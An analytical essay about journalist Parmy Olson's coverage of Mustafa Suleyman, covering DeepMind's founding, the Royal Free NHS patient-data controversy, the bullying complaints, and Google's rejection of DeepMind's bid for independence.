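# Parmy Olson on Mustafa Suleyman, from DeepMind to Microsoft

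## Who Olson and Suleyman are, and what she has written about him

Mustafa Suleyman is a British entrepreneur who co-founded the London artificial intelligence laboratory DeepMind in 2010 and now heads Microsoft AI, the division responsible for Microsoft's consumer AI products. Parmy Olson is a London-based technology columnist at Bloomberg Opinion. She has discussed him in newspaper reports, opinion columns and interviews, but has never devoted a book to him. He is a secondary figure in *Supremacy*, her 2024 book about two other men.

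Olson began in business journalism. She ran the London bureau of Forbes from 2008 to 2012, moved to its San Francisco office, and wrote *We Are Anonymous*, a history of the hacktivist collective. At the Wall Street Journal, she investigated companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, according to the biography accompanying her interview on Keen On America, a podcast by the writer Andrew Keen. She then joined Bloomberg Opinion. Her book *Supremacy* won the £30,000 Financial Times and Schroders prize on 9 December 2024, as Roush (2024) reported in *Bloomberg's Olson wins FT's Business Book of the Year*. According to The Bookseller, the judges look for the "most compelling and enjoyable insight into modern business issues", so they assess insight and readability more than accuracy. Suleyman's own book on AI, *The Coming Wave*, was shortlisted for the prize a year earlier. Olson told Keen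 she had read it and thought it "very good".

### Suleyman's career in outline

Suleyman, born in London in 1984, has no technical training. He studied philosophy and theology at Oxford and dropped out to set up a counselling service for young Muslims. He went on to work for Ken Livingstone, then mayor of London, and later set up a consultancy whose clients included the United Nations and Shell. These details come from *DeepMind co founder Mustafa Suleyman investigated over management style*, a CNBC report carried in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

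- 2010: he founds DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg.
- 2014: Google buys DeepMind, for $650 million according to Greylock's *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman*; other reports put the price at $600 million or "more than $500 million". Suleyman leads the applied division, which includes DeepMind Health, the maker of hospital software whose use of NHS patient records became a public controversy.
- August 2019: he goes on leave, as Turner and Bergen (2019) revealed in *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab*.
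- December 2019: he announces on Twitter that he will join Google in January, a move that Shead (2019) covered in *DeepMind cofounder Mustafa Suleyman comes out of hiding*. He becomes a vice president there, working on AI products and policy.
- January 2022: he joins the venture capital firm Greylock.
- 2022: he co-founds Inflection AI, a start-up that makes a chatbot, with Reid Hoffman and Karén Simonyan.
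- 19 March 2024: Microsoft puts him in charge of consumer AI and hires most of Inflection's staff, according to Bass (2024), in *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind's co-founder*.

Suleyman still led Microsoft AI in September 2026, when Herrera (2026) interviewed him for *Microsoft AI chief* about a proposal that leading laboratories coordinate on safety and tell third parties how capable their models are.

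### Olson's texts, and what kind of evidence each one is

The texts that matter for her view of Suleyman are these:

- Two Wall Street Journal news reports of 2021. One concerned complaints that Suleyman had bullied staff. The other, in May, concerned the spin-out plan, DeepMind's long attempt to become a separate organisation that Google would fund but not control.
- A Bloomberg opinion column of spring 2022, *Google AI Unit's High Ideals Are Tainted With Secrecy*. It was out by 5 April, when Arnold (2022) quoted it in *What about the Alphabet Google DeepMind Personnel Zeitgeist?*
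- Her Bloomberg columns of 2024, again opinion, which take in his move to Microsoft.
- *Supremacy*, a narrative history with a good deal of argument in its later chapters. The American edition came out on 10 September 2024, according to the trade journal Kirkus Reviews.
- Interviews from the weeks around the prize. The two fullest are the one with Keen, in the week of the American election, and the one that Hendrix (2024) published as *The Race for AI Supremacy* on 17 November.

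The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021) credits Olson with the May 2021 report. CNBC credited the report on the bullying complaints to the newspaper without naming a reporter. The evidence that Olson wrote it is her own account to Keen, whom she told that she had written "a very long investigative story" on the subject and thought she had broken it.

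Both Journal reports cite people "familiar with" the events. Readers cannot tell who these people are, how much they saw or whether they hold a grudge. The reporter and editors can, so readers depend on them to check the claims and give the other side a chance to reply. A day after the bullying report, Google and DeepMind told CNBC that an external lawyer had looked into concerns about Suleyman's management style, so the existence of an inquiry no longer rested on anonymous sources alone. The companies declined to say what the lawyer had concluded, so any account of the conclusion still needs a source.

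Olson's columns are signed opinion pieces, and readers can accept her facts while rejecting her conclusions. But the columns also contain reporting. For the 2022 piece she interviewed a former DeepMind employee who had complained of harassment, and Bloomberg verified the woman's identity but did not publish her name. Olson also quoted Matt Whaley, an official of the trade union Unite, and obtained a statement from DeepMind. Her judgement that DeepMind had a "culture of secrecy" is an opinion supported by that reporting. But she also states as fact, without attribution, that an outside law firm found that Suleyman had bullied staff, and that claim needs support even in an opinion column.

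The interviews are the weakest evidence on dates, since Olson was speaking from memory. She told Keen that Google bought DeepMind in 2015, but it was 2014, as she had written in the 2022 column. She could not recall whether Hassabis told staff in April 2020 or April 2021 that the spin-out plan was dead. Her Journal report, which The Verge summarised in May 2021, gave the date as "late last month", so April 2021 is right. She called the planned entity a "general interest corporation" in one interview and a "global interest corporation" in the other. She also described a disagreement between Suleyman, who saw promise in language models (the technology behind chatbots), and Hassabis, who preferred to train AI on games. She placed it a couple of years before ChatGPT, which would mean about 2020. Suleyman had left for Google by then, so a quarrel inside DeepMind must have started earlier.

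Keen made some of the errors. He suggested that Suleyman and Hassabis had met at Oxford, but Hassabis went to Cambridge, as Olson pointed out, and the two knew each other from their youth in London. Keen also said that Google fired Suleyman for his behaviour. Suleyman lost his management post at DeepMind, but Google then gave him a senior job, which he left for Greylock two years later.

### How she tells the founding of DeepMind

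Olson's account of DeepMind's founding begins with the friendship between Suleyman, nicknamed "Moose", and Hassabis's brother. In their twenties, the two of them and Hassabis played poker seriously, and once travelled to Las Vegas for a tournament with their tactics worked out in advance. Later, when Hassabis was doing a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London (UCL), Suleyman thought of studying there too, and Hassabis invited him to some lunchtime lectures. The third founder was Shane Legg, a researcher Hassabis knew at the university.

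Hassabis and Legg wanted to discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks. In 2010 a scientist who raised the subject risked ridicule. Legg told Olson that the three felt unable to talk about it on university premises, so they met for lunch at Carluccio's, a nearby Italian restaurant. There they decided to start a company. A university could not have paid for the computers they needed, and Suleyman had already helped to start a business. British investors showed little interest, and the early money came from wealthy technology figures including Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. This part of Olson's account is better sourced than much of the rest, because she names Legg, who was at the lunches, as her source.

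Olson relies on unnamed people for her account of Suleyman's part in what followed. She told Keen that Hassabis was "the brain" and that she had heard Suleyman described as "the Pied Piper". The nickname is an ambiguous compliment, since the Piper ends the story by leading the town's children away. Several academics and civil servants whom Suleyman interviewed for jobs told her that within 20 minutes of talking to him they felt they had to join, and believed that the company would build AGI and change the world. CNBC also found that opinions of him were divided. Outsiders saw a passionate and thoughtful leader, but one unnamed source with links to DeepMind said that some of Google's more technical staff regarded him as something of an impostor.

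Olson could not say whether the friendship between Hassabis and Suleyman had survived. She thought they were still in touch but sensed some tension, and she paraphrased from memory a remark Hassabis had made to the New York Times that Suleyman owed much of his present position to him. The Council on Foreign Relations calls Suleyman Hassabis's "estranged cofounder" in its summary of a later book, Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Mallaby drew on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis for the book, and on Suleyman as well.

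### The pull of the large technology companies

*Supremacy* follows Hassabis and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Olson uses their careers to make a general argument about money. She explained it most fully in the interview with Hendrix and in *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, her summary of the book.

Hassabis and Altman both started with humanitarian aims. Hassabis hoped that AGI would cure diseases and answer deep scientific questions, and Altman expected it to make everyone richer. But AGI research needs enormous computing power and scarce experts. Olson told Keen that by the time of the Google sale, larger companies were offering DeepMind's researchers two or three times what it could pay. Neither universities nor ordinary investors could close that gap, so DeepMind sold itself to Google, while OpenAI, which had started as a non-profit, took a billion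 dollars from Microsoft.

Both founders saw the danger and tried to guard against it with unusual legal structures. DeepMind's were the ethics board, a partly independent body that was to have legal control over its most powerful AI, and later the spin-out plan. Olson thinks these structures failed because Google and Microsoft, as she told Hendrix, "are optimizing for profit and growth", and a laboratory that cannot survive without their money ends up doing the same. Under what she calls this "gravitational pull", the founders' purposes faded without ever being formally dropped, and the laboratories became "de facto product arms" of their backers.

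Olson extends her argument beyond the two laboratories, writing that in the two years before the book the biggest technology companies also absorbed promising AI start-ups, "structuring the deals in clever ways to avoid antitrust regulations". This description fits her view of Microsoft's deal with Inflection, although she does not name Inflection in the summary.

Olson's argument about cost is hard to dispute, but her argument about control is less secure because the two cases differ. Google owned DeepMind outright, whereas Altman's deal with Microsoft was a partnership that left the larger company without even a board seat, as one reviewer, Price (2024), observed in *AI, ChatGPT, and the Race That Will Change the World*. Olson nonetheless writes of Microsoft "gaining control of OpenAI". If founders can take the money and keep legal control, then it is the need to earn revenue that changes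 their aims, and an ethics board would be a poor defence against that. Olson does not call the outcome inevitable. When Hendrix asked whether the founders could ever have kept their principles, she answered that "maybe" they could not have done so in the world as it is.

Olson attributes what happened to a force of gravity rather than to villains, and she is lenient with the people caught in it. She told Hendrix that she saw no "real Machiavellian intent" in Altman or Hassabis, and told Keen that she did not see the founders "as having malintent". Readers have interpreted her account differently. Andrew Hill, who organises the Financial Times prize, told Five Books that in her account the two men "have been corralled by corporate interests", while Publishers Weekly (2024) described *Supremacy* as a story of humanitarian ideals turning into "brazen profit-seeking".

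In both interviews, Olson excuses Hassabis and Altman, but she does not say whether the same leniency extends to Suleyman. It could apply to him too, since he co-founded DeepMind, led its ethics work, and then started another company that ended up closely tied to a tech giant. But when Keen asked about him directly, they discussed bullying, and she did not make the same excuse. She called Google's decision to give him a senior job "a moral failing of Google" and blamed a "bro culture" in which "these people are able to get away with that kind of behavior". She mostly blames the company, but her remark assumes there was misconduct. Her defence of the founders concerns what became of their ideals, not how one of them treated his staff, and she has not defended him separately on that point.

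### The reviews, and her reply

Reviews of the book were generally warm, including a starred notice in Booklist's *Book Review* (2024). Keen told Olson that the Los Angeles Times had faulted her for not addressing the ethical questions AI raises, and that the Wall Street Journal's reviewer had agreed. She "completely" disagreed. She said the middle of the book had a whole section on ethics, which covered academic research that depends on technology companies for funding and the Google researchers who lost their jobs after warning of bias in language models. She described the last quarter as "almost like a polemic" and said she had worried about pushing too hard while writing it.

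That answers the complaint as Keen worded it, but the reviewers had raised others. In his Los Angeles Times review, *A new book chronicles the battle over AI*, Hiltzik (2024) objected that Olson was "overly captivated by the potential of AI" and gave too little room to the field's long history of hype. He also wondered whether the technology might fizzle out, which looks less likely now. Olson is less credulous than he suggests. She told Hendrix, with some relish, that one former insider had described AGI as the "rapture for nerds".

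Price, apparently the Journal's reviewer, criticised her from the opposite side. He says she treats anyone who fears large-scale harm from AI as a crank, or as a cynic distracting attention from race and gender bias, and he sees no need to choose between the two concerns. Her reply to Keen doesn't answer this criticism, because the ethical problems she lists there are bias and corporate funding, the ones Price says she favours.

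Price also made a criticism that bears on Olson's reliability as a reporter. She writes that Google went back on its promises of independence to DeepMind, but he found "no indication she asked Google for comment". In the 2022 column, however, she printed DeepMind's statement on the harassment case and reported that both DeepMind and Suleyman had declined to comment on his removal.

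## DeepMind Health and the Royal Free patient records

In 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a group of public hospitals, gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to help it build a phone app for doctors and nurses. Neither organisation told the patients. Suleyman, who led DeepMind Health, defended the arrangement when it became public but admitted a year later that DeepMind had made mistakes.

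New Scientist broke this story in April 2016, and Olson came to it late. Her clearest contribution is an April 2019 Wall Street Journal report on the outside panel DeepMind had appointed to scrutinise its health work. Little else by her on the affair is easy to trace. She is not known to have blamed Suleyman for the handling of the records, in *Supremacy* or in her journalism, though she may have done so. The facts of the agreement come from other people, including regulators, campaigners and DeepMind's own staff.

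### What the hospitals handed over

*Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) is the fullest study of the deal. Julia Powles was a legal researcher at Cambridge, and Hal Hodson was the journalist who had broken the story, so he had a stake in the argument.

By their account, doctors at the Royal Free approached DeepMind in July 2015. This led to Streams, an app for spotting acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that contributes to about 40,000 deaths a year in the UK. A hospital laboratory measures creatinine, a waste product, in a patient's blood. A standard NHS formula, introduced in 2014, checks the result for signs of injury. If there are any, Streams sends an alert and the patient's earlier results to a clinician's phone.

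None of this involved machine learning. Dominic King, a surgeon who helped lead DeepMind Health, said people often asked him why an AI company was making a product that didn't use AI. In *Why doesn't Streams use AI?*, King (2017) traced the decision to early meetings with the hospital's clinicians. Powles and Hodson thought neither DeepMind nor the trust had ever properly explained it.

The trust and Google UK signed an eight-page information sharing agreement on 29 September 2015. The campaign group medConfidential (2016) noted that the "cofounder and head of applied AI" signed for Google. That description fits Suleyman, who ran the applied division. If the signature is his, he was directly responsible for terms that DeepMind later conceded were too loose.

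The transfer of records began on 18 November. The records covered every admission, discharge and transfer since 2010, and every blood test from the previous five years. They also included diagnoses unrelated to the kidneys, such as broken bones.

The agreement permitted uses well beyond Streams. DeepMind could build tools for diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems" and a platform called Patient Rescue to provide analytics to NHS hospitals. The agreement did not rule out using AI on the data. DeepMind publicly promised never to link the records to Google accounts, but the agreement contained no such term. A separate, legally non-binding memorandum from January 2016 listed further projects, including predicting which patients would die or need readmission.

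DeepMind announced Streams on 24 February 2016 without mentioning how many records it held. The public learned the number on 29 April, when New Scientist published its investigation, having obtained the agreement through a freedom of information request.

### Why the extra patients mattered

British data protection law at the time distinguished between a data controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a data processor, which handles the data for the controller and only on its instructions. The controller carried the main legal duties and the liability. The agreement named the trust as controller and DeepMind as processor.

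Powles and Hodson argued that DeepMind could be more than a processor despite this label, because it was deciding how to store, structure and test the data, using expertise that the hospitals lacked. They compared DeepMind's role to an example from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, in which a car rental firm hires a tracking company to help recover its cars. The rental firm sets the purpose, but the tracking company uses its own secret methods to decide what to collect and how to analyse it, so it is more than a processor. They therefore thought it "clearly arguable" that DeepMind was a joint controller, which would have made it answerable, alongside the trust, for any breach.

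Their other objection was about consent. An NHS hospital that passes identifiable records to an outside company normally needs each patient's explicit agreement. The exception is "direct care", where the hospital can assume the patient agrees, as when a surgeon hands a patient and their notes over to a nurse. DeepMind and the trust relied on this exception for all 1.6 million people.

The trust's own figures made that hard to defend. It said that acute kidney injury affects more than one in six in-patients. One in six of the whole dataset would be roughly 270,000 people, leaving about 1.3 million whose records DeepMind held without treating them for anything. That estimate is crude, because many people in the dataset may never have been in-patients and Streams also monitors people who turn out to be well. Powles and Hodson admit that the boundary is blurred, but in their conclusion they write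 as if the app could help only a sixth of the patients. Even on a generous count, DeepMind was not providing kidney care to someone who had visited once with a broken wrist and never had the blood test, or to the patients in the dataset who had died.

The two organisations replied, in effect, that any patient might develop a kidney injury later, and that clinicians would then need the patient's history immediately. Powles and Hodson pointed out that, by the same reasoning, DeepMind would be entitled to the records of everyone in the NHS.

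A lawful route existed for uses beyond direct care. The Health Research Authority's Confidentiality Advisory Group can recommend that a project go ahead without individual consent, but DeepMind and the trust did not apply to it. They also did not consult the ICO before the transfer. They began their privacy assessment nine days after signing the agreement, and the only outside check was of server security. They started live tests in December 2015 without registering the app with the medical devices regulator, and later suspended its use for several months to do so. For DeepMind's later research deals with other London hospitals, the partners anonymised the data and obtained research approval first.

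### The ruling and the lawsuit

The National Data Guardian, who advises the government on the use of patient data, took a similar view on consent. She wrote in a letter leaked to Sky News that the transfer had an "inappropriate legal basis", according to The Verge Today's *Google's AI subsidiary was given 'legally inappropriate' access to UK medical data*.

The ICO ruled on 3 July 2017 that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. Its press release, reproduced in WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017), criticised the trust for not adequately informing patients that it would use their data in a test. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017) counts at least four separate failures. The regulator told the trust to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would respect confidentiality in future trials,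 complete a privacy assessment and commission an audit, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Royal Free* (2017). It did not impose a fine, which would have required it to show that the breach was likely to cause "substantial damage or substantial distress". A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017) considers the case very unlikely to meet that test.

The ICO's ruling was narrower than Powles and Hodson's criticism because it concentrated on the testing of Streams in late 2015 and 2016. But the direct care argument was weak for the same reason here, since an app being tested is not yet part of anyone's treatment. In Royal Free London's *Statement re DeepMind data processing agreement during testing phase Streams app*, a spokesperson answered that NHS hospitals routinely test new systems with real patient data before switching them on. That is a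 fair reason to use some real records, but it doesn't explain why the trust needed to share so many.

The ICO made no finding against DeepMind because it treated the company as a data processor. An independent review reached the same conclusion, according to IAPP's *UK ICO rules NHS AI deal violates data protection law*. The regulator did not accept Powles and Hodson's argument that DeepMind was a joint controller, but it upheld their main complaint, that the trust had no proper basis for sharing the records.

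The ICO's *Google DeepMind and class action lawsuit* refers to a later case in which Andrew Prismall, a Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of all the patients whose records were transferred. The High Court dismissed the claim in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. Neither court decided whether DeepMind should have had the records. English law lets one person sue for a large group only if all its members have the same interest in the claim, so Prismall had to rely on facts that were true of every patient and leave out what made any one person's records sensitive. The judges held that, on those shared facts alone, he had no realistic prospect of showing that every patient had a claim worth more than a trivial sum. The breadth of the transfer, which had undermined the trust's defence in 2017, therefore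 helped the companies in court.

### What Suleyman defended, and what he conceded

Suleyman first tried to reassure people by pointing to Google. "As Googlers, we have the very best privacy and secure infrastructure," he told the journalist Alex Hern in May 2016, in *DeepMind has best privacy infrastructure for handling NHS data, says co-founder*, a report reposted by Dissent (2016). This addressed worries about hackers, but many critics were worried about Google itself, and the remark can't have comforted them much.

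That November Suleyman announced a new five-year partnership with the trust. In *Working with the NHS to build lifesaving technology*, Suleyman (2016), then DeepMind's head of health, promised a log of every access to the data and a system that would let the trust see who had looked at a record and why. He also planned to extend Streams to sepsis and organ failure. According to BioSpace's *DeepMind co-founder strikes back at criticism of its NHS data-sharing deal*, he said continuing criticism was "driven by a group with a particular view to peddle". ITPro's *DeepMind's co-founder says access to NHS data is essential* quotes his remarks to Wired: "We absolutely had good reason to access it in the first place." He also said DeepMind was only a processor, like other technology companies working in the field.

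His tone had changed by the day of the ruling. In a joint post, *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) wrote that they had underestimated the complexity of the NHS, the rules on patient data and public fears about a large technology company. They had thought of Streams as a tool for clinicians and had forgotten that they also answered to patients. "We got that wrong, and we need to do better," they wrote. They said it was a mistake not to publicise the work in 2015 and that the first agreement should have been much more detailed.

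Suleyman and King conceded much of the criticism that Suleyman had dismissed eight months earlier as the work of people with an agenda, but their admissions mostly concern communication and paperwork. They did not say that DeepMind had taken too many records, and they stressed that the ICO had accepted DeepMind's status as a processor. They also presented the findings as about the Royal Free, which was legally correct, but Powles and Hodson's evidence suggests that DeepMind had more influence over the project than that implies.

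### The review panel and Google's takeover

Suleyman and King also cited their nine independent reviewers as evidence of good faith, saying they had invited them "long before any regulatory or media criticism". The reviewers included Richard Horton, the editor of The Lancet, and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) dated its launch to February 2016, when DeepMind announced its health division. That was three months after the transfer of records began and only two months before New Scientist's disclosure, but it supports the claim that the panel came before the scandal. Research Professional News was therefore wrong to describe the panel as a response to concerns about the Royal Free project.

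DeepMind paid for the panel, but its members still raised concerns about the company's work. In their first report, they wrote that, as far as they could tell, DeepMind Health did not share its data with Google. But they warned that the public suspected otherwise, which could delay or undermine the division's work, according to Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception* (2017). According to MacSurfer, they warned in 2018 that DeepMind's hold on patient data could eventually bring "monopolistic profits" to Alphabet, Google's parent company. They also urged DeepMind to be clearer about how its health division would make money, according to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*.

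On 13 November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. The Verge Today (2018) reported that research on detecting eye disease and breast cancer would stay at DeepMind. A spokesperson said that the panel had been designed for a British organisation and was unlikely to suit a global one. DeepMind (2019) announced the formal transfer the following September, a few weeks after Suleyman had gone on leave.

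Olson's report, *Google Quietly Disbanded Another AI Review Board Following Disagreements*, summarised on Flipboard, gives a different reason for the panel's closure. Citing people familiar with the matter, she wrote that "disagreements about its effectiveness" had troubled it. The Financial Times and CNBC had already reported in November that the panel would close, but she added evidence of conflict behind the official explanation. The two explanations could both be true, since a company reorganising its health work might well drop a panel that was already causing trouble. Her opening concerns Google's difficulty in governing itself, and she does not single out Suleyman.

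The episode fits Olson's argument that idealistic founders' safeguards give way once a large company controls the work, though its end fits better than its beginning. The agreement was DeepMind's own project with a willing hospital trust, and its worst faults date from when Suleyman's team was running it.

Mallaby complicates her argument further in *The Infinity Machine*, where he writes that DeepMind Health was also meant to earn the income that would make DeepMind independent, which connects it to the spin-out plan. Some of Suleyman's remarks at the time suggest the same motive. In September 2016 he told an audience at London's FutureFest festival that Streams was "our first business that's facing outwards" and spoke of helping to "organize and run" the NHS. Any large income was still some way off, since Powles and Hodson found no mention of payment in the 2015 agreement.

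Olson describes commercial pressure as coming from a laboratory's parent company. If Mallaby is right, DeepMind's founders sought revenue themselves, to get away from the parent company. The panel's questions about the business model would then be more pointed than its members may have known, and DeepMind would have lost a business it was counting on to support itself when Google took over Streams.

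## Suleyman's removal from DeepMind's management and the failed bid for independence

Suleyman stopped running DeepMind's applied division in the summer of 2019, but the public didn't learn of the complaints against him until January 2021. Three months later, Google ended the plan to spin out DeepMind. Olson has told both stories and treats them as separate events in her interviews.

### How the explanation for his leave changed

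Bloomberg revealed the leave on 21 August 2019. Turner and Bergen wrote that it followed "controversy over some of the projects he led", and focused on DeepMind Health. They reported that Suleyman had expanded the unit to 100 people but lost day-to-day control of it in late 2018, when Google announced that it would take over the Streams team. Readers could easily have concluded that the patient data affair had led to his leave. DeepMind's spokeswoman said he was taking time out "after 10 hectic years" and gave no other reason.

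When Suleyman announced his move to Google that December, he said he would work on AI policy with Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, and Kent Walker, its top lawyer. SiliconANGLE's *Google recruits DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman* (2019) quoted an industry analyst who called the appointment a "great example" of Google's ability to attract talent.

Complaints that Suleyman bullied staff became public on 26 January 2021 in the Wall Street Journal's *Artificial Intelligence Will Define Google's Future*. Citing people familiar with the matter, the newspaper reported that DeepMind had hired an outside law firm to investigate the complaints, and that Suleyman had lost most of his management duties in late 2019.

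The Journal broke this story, but Olson's claim to have broken it herself is hard to confirm. Published citations credit the article to Rob Copeland, another Journal reporter, though they may leave out a second author. The article also does not quite match the long investigation she described to Keen. It covers Google's troubles in managing its AI researchers, above all the departure of Timnit Gebru, who had criticised the company's approach to AI, and only a few paragraphs concern Suleyman. Olson broke the Journal's DeepMind story that May, so she may well have supplied those paragraphs.

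In the joint statement confirming the inquiry, Google and DeepMind said that Suleyman had begun professional training as a result, that it was continuing, and that he was "not managing large teams". An unnamed source told CNBC, whose report The Standard carried, that staff had also complained to a member of the panel reviewing DeepMind Health. That panel was already being disbanded by November 2018, so some of the complaints probably predate his leave by many months. Another panel member, the investor Eileen Burbidge, said she was glad the companies had taken the claims seriously and that she was still a "big fan" of his.

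That August, Business Insider's *Trouble at Google's DeepMind and tech workers not going back* (2021) reported that the inquiry had followed years of internal complaints. The site's investigation described bullying and public humiliation, according to Tech Brew's *After DeepMind's cofounder was placed on leave for bullying, Google promoted him* (2021), and at least two incidents reportedly led to confidential settlements of more than $150,000 each. One former employee recalled Suleyman saying "I crush people". These descriptions come from former staff, and a settlement isn't a finding of fault. But the closest thing to a company verdict that has become public is an email, obtained by Business Insider, in which DeepMind's leaders told staff that his management style had fallen short of the standard they expected.

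Suleyman has apologised at least twice. In 2021 he told the Journal that he "drove people too hard" as a co-founder, and apologised "unequivocally" to those affected. On the Greylock podcast in January 2022, he said "I really screwed up". He said he had been "very demanding, and pretty relentless", with unreasonable expectations of what people should deliver and when, and that he remained very sorry for the hurt he had caused. He had been working with a coach, who had recently interviewed some of the people who used to report to him.

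The podcast was a gentle setting for Suleyman's apology, because the host, Reid Hoffman, was an old friend welcoming him to the firm and did not ask about the lawyer's findings or the settlements. Suleyman described complaints from "a couple of colleagues" in 2017 and 2018, which sounds like a smaller problem than the years of complaints that Business Insider reported. He accepted that he had hurt people but did not use the word bullying.

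### The vice-presidency at Google

Tech Brew called Suleyman's move to Google a promotion. The move left only two layers of management between him and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and he gained a seat on the Advanced Technology Review Council, a Google group that vets sensitive AI projects. The companies described the job as an "individual contributor role", meaning that he advised on policy instead of running a large team. Both descriptions can be right, since he gained status but had less authority over other people.

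The Journal reported that the appointment and a tweet in which Dean welcomed Suleyman troubled some DeepMind staff. In 2024, Olson told Keen that the promotion was "a moral failing of Google" and that the company had a history of giving "a hero's welcome" to executives who had behaved badly. Her other example was the head of Android, Google's phone software, who received a large payout after an accusation of harassment. The comparison is loose, because that executive left with money, whereas Suleyman stayed in a narrower job and had to undergo training. Keen also interrupted Olson when she seemed about to qualify her account of Suleyman's new post ("But he didn't have—").

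Her judgement is easier to defend from the complainants' point of view. For more than a year, the public record showed only that Suleyman had taken a break because he was tired and had come back as a vice-president. Google did not announce any limits on his new role until the Journal asked.

### Olson's column on secrecy

Olson returned to the case in her 2022 column, which was mainly about a different complaint. A former DeepMind employee, whom the Financial Times called Julia, had published an open letter about how the company handled that complaint. According to Fortune, she had complained in December 2019 that a senior researcher had sexually assaulted her twice. DeepMind told her she would face disciplinary action if she discussed the matter with her manager or colleagues. It later admitted that telling her this was wrong. By her account, the researcher received a promotion and a company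 award while the process dragged on. DeepMind dismissed him without severance in September 2020.

Olson states that Suleyman had no involvement in this case, and Fortune also describes the two cases as unrelated. She brings him in to explain why staff might have been afraid to complain. She cites Matt Whaley, the Unite official, who had advised DeepMind employees. He found them more afraid of the consequences of speaking up than workers at other technology companies, and said they "felt management would be backed up no matter what". He said they were also put off by how DeepMind had appeared to protect executives in the past. Olson gives Suleyman's move to Google as "an example that wouldn't have inspired confidence".

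Olson makes that connection herself. Whaley does not name Suleyman in the column, and what he told Fortune fits Suleyman poorly. Whaley said that the people he helped believed DeepMind had put the perpetrators' technical skills ahead of their own safety, but Suleyman had no technical training. Since 2018 Whaley has advised five DeepMind employees on sexual harassment complaints, and he has also advised on several bullying cases. But he works for a union that is trying to recruit in the industry, and people who seek a union's help are more likely than their colleagues to distrust management.

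No published document confirms the column's statement that the law firm found bullying. Olson may have learned of such a finding from her sources, but in 2024 she was more cautious, telling Keen that there were "allegations of bullying" and that a lawyer had come in to see what was going on. The public evidence supports that version, and also that Suleyman lost his management post and apologized. The column is also a little ungenerous about the apology, quoting only the word "demanding" from the podcast, while Fortune included his admission that he had "really screwed up".

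Olson ends by urging DeepMind to remove confidentiality clauses from harassment settlements. She argues that companies designed these clauses to protect trade secrets, not to cover harassment, and that silencing victims leaves perpetrators free to harass again. She points to new laws in California and Washington state that protect people who speak out despite having signed such clauses, and to a pledge by several British universities to stop using them in sexual harassment cases.

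The argument is sensible, but neither of Olson's DeepMind examples shows a confidentiality clause at work. Julia never received a settlement offer and signed nothing; the threat of discipline kept her quiet. In discussing Suleyman, Olson leaves out the confidential settlements that Business Insider had reported eight months earlier, which would have supported her argument much better. Whaley gave Fortune another useful example when he said he had dealt with worse cases at DeepMind than Julia's but could not describe them because of non-disclosure agreements. Olson concedes that openness might damage a company's reputation for a while, but she does not consider that some victims want confidentiality too, or that an employer might pay less without it.

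### The ethics board and the spin-out plan

The dispute over DeepMind's independence began with its sale. Olson told Keen that Facebook offered $800 million, and that DeepMind's founders turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg would not accept the ethics board. Google offered $650 million and agreed to the board. If those figures are right, the founders gave up $150 million to get the board. Suleyman told Hoffman that Google's executives thought the founders were "pretty nuts" to be working on AGI in 2014, and nuts to want a board to manage its long-term consequences.

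Accounts differ on what became of the board. Olson told Keen that it "never actually happened". The Economist reported in 2019 that the board owned any AGI that DeepMind created, as The Verge recalled in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. In *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby describes a meeting at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Suleyman told Hoffman that the founders had made many mistakes in how they "attempted to set up the board", and that he wasn't sure anyone could call it a success. Most likely, a group did meet but never gained working control of anything. Olson's remark is true of the board the founders had bargained for, but it goes too far if she meant that no board ever met.

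The founders' next chance at independence came in 2015, when Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet. Some of its ventures, such as the driverless car business Waymo, became separate companies within the group, and Google told the founders that DeepMind could do the same. They wanted more independence than this. According to Olson, they spent years working with lawyers on a new kind of organisation that would prevent any single corporation from controlling AGI.

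Olson gave the proposed structure different names in different interviews, and neither is an established type of company in Britain. She told Hendrix that it was "almost like a nonprofit" and compared it to a United Nations body. In her Journal report, she wrote that the founders had suggested the legal structure used by nonprofits. A nonprofit has to keep its profits for its stated purpose rather than pay them to shareholders, so Google would have been financing research without an owner's usual claim on the returns.

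The plans were so far along that DeepMind flew its entire staff to a retreat in Scotland, where the founders announced that the company would become a separate organisation. They approached Barack Obama, Al Gore, and people connected with the United Nations and various universities about joining its board. Olson told Hendrix that some of them had agreed to serve, but she did not say which, so it is unclear from her account whether Obama or Gore accepted.

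Olson's biggest addition in *Supremacy* is the term sheet she says she discovered, in which Google promised to fund the new organisation with $15 billion over ten years. A term sheet records a deal's main points before lawyers draft the contracts, and it usually does not bind either side to complete the deal. Even so, an average of $1.5 billion a year would have been more than twice DeepMind's 2019 loss, which the Journal put at $649 million. If the signed document was as she describes it, Google had taken the founders' plan seriously. She did not tell Keen who had shown her the document or described it to her.

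Hassabis told the staff in April 2021 that the talks were over. Google's reason, Olson reported that May, was that nonprofit status made no sense after all the money it had put into DeepMind. The objection is reasonable for an owner, but it is odd given the term sheet, because Google already knew how much DeepMind cost when it offered to keep funding it.

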